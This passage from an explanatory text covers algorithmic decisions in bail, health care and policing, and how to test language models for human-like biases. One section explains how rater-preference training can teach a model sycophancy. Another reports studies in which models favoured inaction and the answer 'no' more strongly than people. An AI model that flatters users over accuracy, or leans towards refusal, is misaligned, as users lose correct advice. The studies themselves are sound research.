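In most of the studies that Grove and colleagues collected, the researchers could find out what had happened to everyone. But when a judge does not release a defendant, bail records cannot show whether he would have returned to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

A simulation can underestimate missed court dates if it makes the obvious assumption that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. At the hearing, 40 of them cannot say where they will be living, and 60% of those would miss their court date, compared with 10% of the other 60. The judge notices this and detains the 40, and 6 of the 60 she releases miss their date. A model that learns from the released defendants will estimate a 10% risk for everyone with this record, so a simulation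 that releases all 100 will forecast 10 missed dates. The true number would be 24 + 6 = 30. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that estimates which ignore such hidden information can be badly biased.

If the judge had instead detained 40 people for a reason unrelated to risk, such as their manner, the released and the detained would have been equally risky, and the simple assumption would have been correct. An analyst can't tell from the records which of these happened, because they look the same either way.

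The other obstacle is that judges may have aims beyond the outcome the model predicts, which economists call omitted payoffs. A judge might detain a man who is very likely to return to court because she fears that he will attack his wife. Her decision looks like a mistake if the court scores her only on missed court dates. The problem is worse in sentencing, because judges also weigh deterrence and what the offender deserves. Researchers can reduce the problem by studying decisions for which the law allows few aims, and by checking whether the model does worse than the judges on other outcomes, such as violent crime.

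### A repair, worked through

Courts often assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges release far more people than others. Researchers can use these differences to work around the problem of selective labels. In this invented example, "failure" means a missed court date, and each judge has 1,000 defendants.

| | Released | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 198 | 22% |
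| Lenient judge, then the model | 700 | 108 | 15.4% |
| Stricter judge | 700 | 140 | 20% |

The lenient judge releases 900 people, and 198 of them fail. The model ranks those 900 by risk and removes the 200 riskiest, of whom 90 fail. That leaves 700 people released, of whom 108 fail. The stricter judge also releases 700 people, and 140 of them fail, so the model has 32 fewer failures at the same release rate, a reduction of 23%.

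The model chose people to detain only from those the lenient judge had released. The court knows how those people behaved, so nobody had to guess what a detained person would have done. Comparing the model with judges at the same release rate also ensures that it does not get credit simply for detaining more people.

The calculation assumes that:

- random assignment gave the two judges the same mixture of defendants;
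- both judges release people on similar conditions, so that a given defendant would be equally likely to return whichever judge released him;
- the model learned from other defendants, because otherwise it could have memorised which of these 900 failed;
- the two judges make equally good use of what only they can see at the hearing.

The last assumption is the hardest to check. The lenient judge detained 100 people before the model removed another 200, leaving the 700 in the middle row. If she was unusually good at spotting people who would fail, part of the gap is due to her rather than the model. To account for the whole gap, she would have to have caught 32 more people who would have failed than the stricter judge would have caught with only 100 detentions.

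The two judges' failure rates allow a rough check. The rate is 20% for the judge who releases 70% of defendants and 22% for the judge who releases 90%. If it kept rising at that pace, a judge who released everyone would have a failure rate of 23%, or 230 per 1,000 defendants, so about 32 of the 100 people whom the lenient judge detained would have failed. The lenient judge's skill could then explain the whole gap only if the stricter judge's 100 detentions included nobody who would have failed, which is hard to believe. Extrapolating from two judges gives weak evidence, but the method becomes useful with dozens. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) used the random assignment of New York bail judges to correct for unobserved outcomes, and the corrected algorithms also predicted more accurately.

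With 700 people on each side, a gap of 32 failures is only a little more than twice its standard error, so a court should pool data from many judges before acting on it. And the repair can test only a policy stricter than the lenient judge's, so it can't show what would happen if the court released the 100 people she detained.

### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this reasoning to bail hearings in New York City. Its model used gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about what the judges might have seen.

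In one simulation, the model cut crime by up to 24.7% while detaining as many people as the judges did, or cut detention by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These results are opposite ends of a range of policies, so a city could not have both in full. Violent crime and racial disparities also fell in the simulations, which makes it less likely that the judges were giving up accuracy to reduce them. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, "crime" in the 24.7% figure is mostly failure to appear in court, so the figure does not mean that robberies would fall by a quarter. The simulated policy also follows the model in every case, and a court where judges can override it may gain much less.

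The judges in the study released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Many of their errors involved the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people whose latest charge was minor, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the latest charge was serious. Sunstein (2019), in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases*, named this "Current Offense Bias" and considered it a relative of availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. The charge is the most prominent item in the file, but this explanation is still a guess, because the study did not examine what the judges were thinking.

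Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict what the judges would decide, instead of what the defendants would do. Decisions based on that model would have reduced crime more than the judges' own decisions did, which extends Dawes's result to a real court. The model ignored what judges pick up at hearings, so it should have done worse than they did if that information were mostly useful. Its success suggests that the judges lost more through inconsistency and irrelevant cues than they gained from unrecorded facts.

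### Mistakes that no set of values can excuse

A defender of the judges can still say they had a goal the researchers did not measure. Rambachan (2024) addressed this objection in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, using the same New York records. He made weaker assumptions about what judges want and asked whether any reasonable set of preferences could explain a given judge's releases.

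In an invented example, two groups of defendants differ only in age. A judge detains the older group and releases the younger one, 40% of whom miss their court date. Cases are assigned at random, and more lenient judges release nearly all of the older group. Their results show that at most 30% of that group would miss court. However much the first judge dislikes detaining people, she should release the older group before the younger one. Since she did the opposite, either she misjudged the risks or she cares about age for its own sake. To conclude that she misjudged the risks, a researcher has to assume that she doesn't care about age for its own sake.

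Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes of this kind. The figure counts judges who make detectable mistakes, and doesn't measure how many decisions were wrong or how accurate a model would be. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*, which reports that he analysed 758,027 decisions, wrongly concluded from this figure that algorithms would be "20% more accurate" than judges.

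His conclusion about replacing judges is also more cautious than the headline figures from the earlier study. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, an algorithm that made only the decisions where judges make systematic mistakes would improve on leaving every decision to judges. If the algorithm made every decision, whether it did better would depend on how society weighs detention against missed court dates. A court could look for the types of case where its judges make these mistakes and introduce the model there first.

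The pattern may extend beyond bail. Laqueur and Copus (2024) used algorithms to evaluate parole decisions and concluded that boards keep many people in prison past their minimum sentence even though these people pose a low risk to the public.

### Laboratory comparisons

Researchers can remove both obstacles by running an experiment in which people and algorithms get the same facts about defendants whose later behaviour is already known. Dressel and Farid (2018) showed 400 online participants short descriptions of real defendants, including their sex, age, charge and earlier offences. Each participant predicted whether each of 50 defendants would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, and the commercial tool COMPAS was right 65% of the time. Many readers concluded that the tool was no better than untrained people.

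Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, with participants right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. But the original design had helped the participants, who saw only a few facts, all useful, and learned after each answer whether they had been right. About half of the defendants had been rearrested, so the participants also couldn't make the mistake of ignoring a low rate of reoffending.

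When Lin and colleagues changed these conditions, the algorithms did better than people. Only 11% of defendants were rearrested for violent crime. COMPAS's predictions about violent crime were right 89% of the time, while participants' were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. Participants overestimated the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them about the low rate, much like the people who ignored the share of engineers in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

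The 89% is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who predicted that nobody would be rearrested would also have been right 89% of the time. A better comparison is how well people and algorithms rank defendants by risk. With only the basic facts, people ranked defendants about as well as the algorithms did. In one dataset, Lin and colleagues gave both people and algorithms ten more facts, on matters such as work and drug use. These improved a statistical model that the researchers had fitted themselves, but helped people little. The half of the defendants whom participants then considered riskiest contained 58% of those who reoffended, compared with 50% for a random half. The half picked by the LSI-R, an established tool, contained 74%, and the half picked by the researchers' model contained 80%.

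The participants were not judges and did not meet the people they assessed. An experienced judge might do better, or might do worse if distracted by a noisy courtroom. So the laboratory results are good evidence that algorithms use a long list of recorded facts better than people do, but weak evidence of how algorithms would compare with a judge at a hearing.

### How accurate the tools in use are

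Vendors and evaluators usually report a tool's accuracy as an AUC, which stands for "area under the curve". Pick at random one person who went on to reoffend, $X_1$, and one who did not, $X_0$. The AUC is the probability that the tool gave the reoffender the higher score $r$, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr\big(r(X_1) > r(X_0)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big(r(X_1) = r(X_0)\big)$$

Suppose that two reoffenders scored 5 and 3, and three people who did not reoffend scored 4, 2 and 1. Pairing each reoffender with each of the others gives six pairs. The reoffender had the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

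A 2021 review by Desmarais and colleagues covered six tools for pretrial decisions, including COMPAS and the PSA. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUC values in the review ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. At those values, when a tool compares a person who had the predicted outcome with one who did not, it ranks the wrong person as higher risk roughly 27% to 36% of the time. Sentencing tools had AUC values between 0.57 and 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people.

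A court needs to know whether a tool is calibrated and how it compares with officials, but an AUC shows neither. If a tool is calibrated, about 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk of reoffending go on to reoffend. Doubling every probability would not change the AUC, because the ranking would stay the same, but a judge who detains everyone above a fixed threshold would detain many more people. Few evaluations report calibration. Selective labels can also distort an AUC, because evaluators usually calculate it only on released people.

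Deployed tools have not always done better than judges when researchers have compared the two. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an analysis of data from a bail trial in Wisconsin in which the PSA's recommendations misclassified more people than judges did on their own. The PSA also had a higher rate of false positives, recommending cash bail for more people who would not have reoffended. This result is compatible with the New York study because the tools were different. Kleinberg and colleagues built a new model from a large local dataset and chose its threshold to match the judges' release rate, while Wisconsin used a nine-factor points table with a threshold that someone else had chosen. A court that adopts a tool like Wisconsin's cannot count on the gains that researchers simulated for the New York model.

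Most deployed tools are simple scores like the PSA, and none of these results measures how well a 2026 language model would perform. Such a model could read the police report and use some of the detail that a points table omits, such as how badly a victim was hurt. It might also react to irrelevant wording. A court would need a new comparison to find out which effect is larger.

### Deciding whether a task suits a model

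Some decisions depend only partly on a prediction, or not at all. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues use carrying an umbrella as an example of a decision that does depend on one, since the choice depends on whether it will rain and has no effect on the weather. Detaining a defendant is similar, because the judge needs to know what the defendant would do if released. But a court that wants to know whether text reminders bring people back to court faces a causal question, which it can't answer by ranking defendants by risk, however accurately.

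For decisions that do depend on a prediction, an office can check four conditions before it pays for a model.

A model needs many similar cases to learn from, and the office should count how many had the rarer outcome as well as the total. A benefits agency with 10,000 claims and 40 proven frauds has only 40 examples of fraud.

**The outcome must be measurable** without relying on the judgement that the model would replace. Missed court dates meet this condition easily. Rearrests are less reliable because they depend partly on where the police patrol. Asylum decisions seldom have an outcome that can be measured this way.

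To check whether conditions have stayed stable, the office can build the model on older cases and test it on the most recent year. If a court began sending reminders after the older cases, the model will overstate the risk of missed court dates, and the test will reveal the error.

**The data omit few decisive facts.** The office can take a sample of cases in which the model and the official disagree, read the official's reasons, and count how often those reasons mention a fact missing from the data. It should then check, where the outcome is known, whether those facts made the official right. If the same missing fact appears repeatedly, such as custody in another county, the office can add a field for it to the form and test the model again.

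## Choosing what the model is trained to predict

Once a court decides that a model is worth building, someone must choose which column of the old records it will learn to predict. Developers call this column the label. Often nobody recorded what matters legally, so developers use a proxy, something similar that the office already has on file. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives the example of an employer who defines good employees as people who are rarely late. If immigrants tend to live further from work and so are late more often, the model will give them lower scores even when they are better at the job.

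Label bias arises when a proxy differs systematically from the true outcome. Human judgement can cause it when officials write the records the label comes from, when the label is itself an official's past decision, or, in a language model, when the label is what somebody liked.

### Records that officials produce

An arrest shows that a police officer noticed something and chose to act on it. A substantiated report of child abuse shows that a caseworker found enough evidence, which depends on how much time she had to investigate and what her office counts as enough. A wrongful accusation of fraud, like those in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, can remain in the data as a proven case until somebody corrects it.

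Risk assessment instruments predict rearrest, missed court dates or new convictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that validation studies often pay too little attention to how records of these events are produced. This would matter less if police missed offences at random. But *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research in Seattle which found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same.

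American hospitals provide a well-documented case of a bad proxy. Many use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one such algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores. The developers had left race out of the inputs, yet at that cut-off Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

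The model was trained to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. Its scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They received less care for the same illness, so scores that predicted cost accurately understated their need relative to that of White patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that cost would have passed a conventional check of a measure's validity.

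To estimate the effect on patients, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

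| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could have defended any of these labels, and each model could predict the others' outcomes to some degree. Yet the choice of label nearly doubled the number of Black patients who would get help. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. When it worked with the researchers to replace cost with an index of cost and health, the measured bias fell by 84%.

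Chronic conditions are also an imperfect label, because people who seldom see a doctor will have fewer diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared laboratory results and blood pressure, which depend less on anyone's opinion, and again found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

The hospital's doctors could decide whom to enrol, but they did little to correct the error. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black, a difference well within chance. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands, 26.9% would have been Black.

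### How a loop forms

A biased label can do more damage when the model's output affects later records. Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 1,000 offences a year. The police send 20 patrols to North and 10 to South, and each patrol makes five arrests. The police therefore record 100 arrests in North and 50 in South, and a model trained on arrests rates crime in North as twice as high. Each year the police chief moves two patrols to the district with the higher rating.

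| Year | Patrols, North and South | Arrests, North and South |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 and 10 | 100 and 50 |
| 2 | 22 and 8 | 110 and 40 |
| 3 | 24 and 6 | 120 and 30 |
| 6 | 30 and 0 | 150 and 0 |

By year 6 the data show no crime in South, and the model looks more accurate every year because it correctly predicts where the arrests will be. If the chief instead divided the patrols in proportion to arrests, the split would stay at 20 and 10 rather than widening, but no amount of new data would reveal the mistake.

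*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) proves mathematically why such systems can keep sending police to the same neighbourhood whatever its true crime rate. Including crimes that residents report weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. If residents of each district reported another 100 offences, North would lead by 200 to 150 instead of 100 to 50, but the chief would still move patrols north. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes work by Lum and Isaac, who found that PredPol, a commercial policing model, reinforced existing inequities by marking predominantly Black neighbourhoods as hotspots.

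Ensign and Friedler also show that correcting the model's inputs can stop the loop. In the example, an analyst could divide arrests by patrols, which gives five arrests per patrol in both districts. A benefits office has the same problem if it finds fraud only in the claims it investigates. It can use some of its checks on randomly chosen claims to estimate how common fraud is in each group.

The two districts also show why adding data can make a bail model worse at predicting crime even as it gets better at predicting arrests. Suppose a defendant from North and a defendant from South each have two earlier arrests. In year 1 the police catch an offender in North twice as often, so the northern defendant has probably committed about half as many offences. A model that includes the district will still rate him as the higher risk, because he is more likely to be arrested again.

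Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a rule for simple models. A developer should leave out a fact if, with the other inputs held fixed, it is associated with a higher value of the proxy but a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse. They tested the rule on 25,918 felony cases from an American county, but had to simulate the true offending because nobody can observe it. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped if residents of heavily policed areas offended less than other people of the same age and record, and hurt if they offended sufficiently more. Nobody can tell from the county's data which is true.

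The researchers had firmer evidence for health care, where need is measurable. Using a synthetic version of the hospital data, they kept cost as the label but removed past costs and demographic facts from the inputs. The model with fewer inputs found more patients with at least three chronic conditions than the full model did, whatever the size of the programme. An office stuck with a poor label can therefore still reduce the damage by removing some of the inputs.

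### Models that copy past decisions

A developer can train the model to predict what officials decided instead of searching for an outcome to predict. A British medical school did this in the 1980s when it had too many applicants to sort by hand. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that the school's program learned from earlier admissions and disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background, as the school's selectors apparently had.

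Even an official without such prejudices may decide differently in a hurry than with time to think. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, give the example of a model that predicts the diagnosis a radiologist makes in the moment, although the hospital wants the one she would reach on reflection. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether models pick up more bias from quick choices than from considered ones.

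Agan and colleagues asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of strangers' recommendations. Each recommendation carried a randomly assigned name that suggested a race and gender but gave no information about the film. Some participants were told they had only five minutes and watched a clock count down in milliseconds. Others were told they had fifteen minutes, which was plenty. Participants with more time favoured recommendations from their own group by 1.4 percentage points, and rushed participants did so by 3.1 points. The researchers then trained one model on each set of choices and used both to rank films for the same new participants. The model trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, compared with about one place higher for the other model.

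A second experiment with 753 white men found no significant favouritism in either rushed or unhurried choices. But the model trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 3.3 places higher, and the model trained on unhurried choices ranked them 1.9 places higher. A model averages over many choices, which removes much of their random variation, so even a slight preference can have a large effect on the ranking. An office that tests its officials' decisions and finds no bias could still get a biased ranking from a model trained on those decisions.

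The evidence that haste itself makes people more biased is weaker. It rests on a 1.7-point gap in the first experiment that the second did not reproduce. Agan (2025), in a trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, planned a repeat with 3,200 participants and a one-minute limit for some. According to the registration, each half of that trial can reliably detect only gaps of at least 2.1 points, so it could miss an effect as small as the original one. The entry, last updated in July 2025, lists no results.

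Agan and colleagues also examined Facebook, where people scroll through posts quickly but take more care over whom to add as a friend. Among 662 American users, the News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than other posts that the user wanted to see just as much. The researchers found no such gap in friend suggestions. A smaller study in India found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims. The two algorithms differ in other ways, so these results fit the explanation about haste but cannot prove it.

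None of the participants was an official at work. Still, an immigration office that has both hurried screening decisions and reasoned written rulings has some reason to prefer the rulings as training data, provided they cover the same kinds of case. If the rulings cover only contested claims, the office can ask officials to decide a random sample of the screened files again, with ample time. It can then train a second model to predict where the hurried and unhurried decisions differ, and use those predictions to correct the model trained on the hurried ones. Agan and colleagues propose a similar correction for online platforms, using surveys of what people say they want. Such a correction can't remove a prejudice that officials still hold after reflection.

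### When copying officials still helps

One argument for copying is that the model of New York judges outperformed the judges. A copy removes noise but keeps bias. In the earlier sentencing example, where the bias was 2 months and the noise 4, a copy would therefore cut the mean squared error from 20 to 4. If the bias were 4 months and the noise 2, the error would fall only to 16.

Copying therefore helps most when officials make different mistakes that cancel out on average. The medical school's program failed because its selectors erred in the same direction. Copying also requires a file that contains most of what officials rightly consider. The office should check the copy against real outcomes or an expert panel on at least a sample of cases.

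A model trained to copy officers' decisions can also increase an error they share. Suppose that officers wrongly refuse 55% of asylum claims of a certain type and grant the other 45%. A model that always gives the most common decision will refuse all of them. This removes the inconsistency between officers, but it also removes each applicant's chance of getting an officer who would have granted the claim.

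### What raters reward

Developers first train a language model to continue text, then commonly use people's ratings to make its answers more useful. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a second model to give each answer a reward, $r$, so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

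The developer then trains the language model to give answers that get a high reward. Because the labels are raters' preferences, the reward depends on whatever raters like about an answer as well as on whether it is correct.

Suppose that raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one 70% of the time when both have the same tone. By the formula, correctness raises the reward by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Suppose they also prefer an answer that agrees with the user 60% of the time when both are equally correct. Agreement then raises the reward by about 0.41. If the two effects add, a correct answer that contradicts the user still has a higher reward than a wrong answer that agrees.

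But raters may be unable to check a legal citation, and might pick the correct answer only 55% of the time. Being correct then adds 0.20 to the reward, and a wrong answer that agrees with the user gets the higher reward. This is one way a model can learn sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's view.

A benefits office that tunes a drafting model on its caseworkers' ratings could create the same problem. A caseworker may rate a draft highly because it supports what she has already decided. The office can use raters who did not decide the case, have them check the draft against the file before they score it, and record accuracy separately from style.

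### Choosing an outcome, step by step

The developer should begin with the legal purpose of the decision. For bail, the law might allow detention only to make sure that a defendant returns to court or to protect others from serious harm. "Any new arrest" would then be a poor outcome to predict, because it includes arrests for minor offenses such as shoplifting.

*Algorithms as discrimination detectors*, by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020), argues that algorithms require far more specificity than is usually possible with human decisions. A written choice of outcome gives a critic something definite to challenge. The developer should next list the possible labels and ask who produces each record, and under what pressure:

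| Possible label | Who produces the record | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | Clerk or judge | One judge excuses a late arrival and another does not |
| Any new arrest | Police | Number of patrols, arrest targets |
| New arrest for violence | Victims and police | Victims' willingness to report |
| New conviction for violence | Prosecutors and courts | Plea bargains, missing witnesses, delay |

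The developer then trains two versions of the same model, each on a different one of these labels, and compares their rankings. If each version picks the riskiest 100 of 1,000 defendants and only 60 people are on both lists, the choice of label changes the result for 80 people. The comparison doesn't need a huge dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to detect the problem with cost as a label.

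Finally, people who know the work should read the files of those 80 defendants without being told which version picked whom. A clerk may know that one courtroom records every late arrival as a missed date, and a defence lawyer may recognise a street where police arrest people for minor offences. If these readers repeatedly point to how one kind of record is made, the developer should correct or drop the label based on it.

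Examining what a model is trained to predict can stop a bad system before it affects anyone. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes a hospital model that predicted length of stay so that case managers could concentrate on patients likely to leave soon. Patients from poorer areas tended to stay longer, so using the model would have directed help away from them. The developers abandoned it before deployment.

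## Testing language models for human-like biases

An agency that buys a language model usually did not choose the text the model was trained on or the ratings that shaped its answers. The agency can still test the model's output for biases by changing one irrelevant detail in a file, as psychologists did with judges. This test is easier to run on a model than on a judge, because the agency can give both versions of the file, hundreds of times each, to a model that keeps no memory between sessions.

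### A paired test, worked through

Suppose that a court is considering a model that proposes sentences. The tester makes two copies of a burglary file that differ only in the prosecutor's request, which is 60 months in one and 20 in the other. The model proposes 30 months after the higher request and 18 after the lower one. The anchoring index is the shift in the answer divided by the gap between the anchors:

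$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{30 - 18}{60 - 20} = \frac{12}{40} = 0.30$$

An index of 0 means the request made no difference, and 1 means the proposal changed by one month for every month's change in the request. The judges who considered demands of 34 and 12 months had an index of about 8/22, or 0.36, so this model would be nearly as easy to sway as they were.

The same design works for other details that should not matter. The tester can write that 80% of defendants return after a text reminder or that 20% do not (framing), swap the order of the options, or add a line in which the official states a view. These variations have no numerical gap to divide by, so the tester counts how often the answer changes. Order had a large effect in *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared three older models on choices between two items. The choice depended on which item came first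 in 30% of cases for the best model and 66% for the worst.

### Repeat runs and the model's own noise

Language models choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to identical input. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, a thought experiment about sacrificing one person to save several. GPT-4o answered "yes" 41.5% of the time and "no" 30.7%, and mostly avoided a clear answer in the rest.

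The tester should therefore run each version of the burglary file many times. The spread of answers to one version measures the model's own noise, much as repeat files measure an official's occasion noise. If the proposals for each version have a standard deviation of 4 months, the standard error of the difference between two averages of ten runs is

$$4 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{1}{10}} \approx 1.8 \text{ months}$$

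Dividing this by the 40-month gap gives about 0.045, so the index for this file probably lies between 0.21 and 0.39.

More runs would narrow that range, but only for this burglary. Even ten thousand runs on five files would be evidence only about those five, so a court that wants to know how the model handles fraud or assault needs to test it on more files that involve those crimes.

Developers can turn a setting called temperature down to zero so that a model gives nearly the same answer each time it reads the same text, but trivial changes in wording can still change the answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral questions were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". A tester who runs a model at temperature zero should reword each file in several harmless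 ways and treat the variation between those answers as noise.

### Advice that favours inaction and the word "no"

Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by inaction over equal or smaller harm caused by action. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested people and language models for it in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They first gave 22 realistic dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. In the 13 moral dilemmas, on matters such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more strongly than people. The result held in a second study with 474 participants and in a third with 491, which used everyday dilemmas from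 Reddit.

The second study also found that most of the models, unlike people, tended to answer "no". The models' advice could therefore flip when the question was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite choice.

A benefits office can measure a model's bias towards answering "no" by asking about the same decision in two ways. Suppose an official asks whether to suspend a family's payments, and the model answers "yes" in 20% of runs. When she asks whether to keep paying, it answers "no" in 40%. Both answers recommend suspension, so the two rates should be equal. Their average, 30%, is an estimate of how often the model favours suspension. Compared with that estimate, the model answers "no" 10 percentage points more often than expected under either wording.

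That 30% may reflect facts of the case that favour paying, rather than omission bias. The office can test for the bias by changing which outcome requires action. In one version, payments continue unless the official stops them. In the other, they lapse unless she renews them. A model with omission bias will recommend paying more often in the first version than in the second, although the family's circumstances are the same.

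Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. A version of Llama 3.1 without that training did not show them, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Rewarding answers that people like could be expected to have this effect, since a cautious refusal seldom offends a rater. But the comparison covers one family of models and doesn't identify which part of the training is responsible.

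The models in these studies date from early 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced them several times. Researchers now study the successors but are still working out how to isolate the two biases from other effects. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which includes GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, separates a model's stance on the dilemma from its preference for a word or for a position in the list of answers. *OMIT the Action* (2026) proposes a measure of omission bias that does not depend on framing. An office cannot tell from the results for GPT-4o whether a current model has the same biases.

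We also learn little about judges from the comparison with members of the public. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran compared GPT-4o with judges, using materials from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. In a simulated appeal by a defendant convicted of war crimes, the materials varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court. The judges' rulings depended on sympathy but not on precedent, and GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried prompting it to decide more like the judges, but this did not work.

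If the law makes sympathy irrelevant to an appeal, GPT-4o came closer to the legal standard than the judges did. Someone who thinks judges should soften harsh rules would conclude that the judges did better. The comparison covers only one case and one older model.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning models reason at length in writing before they answer, and developers can limit the length of this reasoning in tokens, the word fragments that models process. Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive thinking that slower thought can correct, so longer reasoning might make a model less biased. Kraishan (2026) tested this in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* on seven models from four families, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

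The test used 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases. They came from a benchmark of 30,000 tests by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. Each scenario had a plain version and one with a trigger such as an anchor, and the model picked a point on a scale of $n$ options. With ten runs per version and 12,350 calls in all, Kraishan computed

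$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n - 1}$$

where $\mu_T$ and $\mu_C$ are the average choices with and without the trigger, and $k$ is +1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction typical of people. On an 11-point scale, an anchor that moves the average choice from 5 to 7 in that direction gives a score of 0.2.

Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models that answered directly. Their shifts were 0.031 larger on average, a difference that chance could explain. Raising the limit on reasoning tokens did not reliably reduce bias either. This is weaker evidence about longer reasoning than the design suggests, because the limit often had little effect on how much the models wrote. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and two other models often exceeded the lowest limit. Only Claude's reasoning grew clearly longer as the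 limit rose, and it averaged just 620 tokens at the highest limit.

Measuring the size of a shift without its direction can also overstate bias. A size cannot be negative, so random variation between runs pushes it above zero even in an unbiased model. If reasoning made answers more variable, the extra variation would look like added bias.

The directions were more surprising than the sizes:

| Bias | Average score | Direction |
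|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | As in people, in all seven models |
| Framing | −0.336 | Reversed in all seven |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | Reversed in all seven, but the five scenarios disagree widely |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | Reversed in all seven, not statistically reliable |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | Reversed in all seven, not statistically reliable |
| Availability | −0.035 | No clear effect |

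A tester who checked these results only for the human framing effect would find none and would miss a large shift in the opposite direction. Kraishan suggests that training for "rational" answers may have overcorrected the models.

The loss aversion score may have a simpler explanation. Kraishan notes that someone who only maximised expected value would produce the same reversal on these choices. If so, the two versions differ in a way that matters to a rational decision, and the shift is not an error by that standard. The scenarios may need correcting rather than the models. An agency that writes its own tests can also change something relevant by mistake, so it should have people who do the work check that each change is irrelevant to the decision.

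### Models that check earlier work

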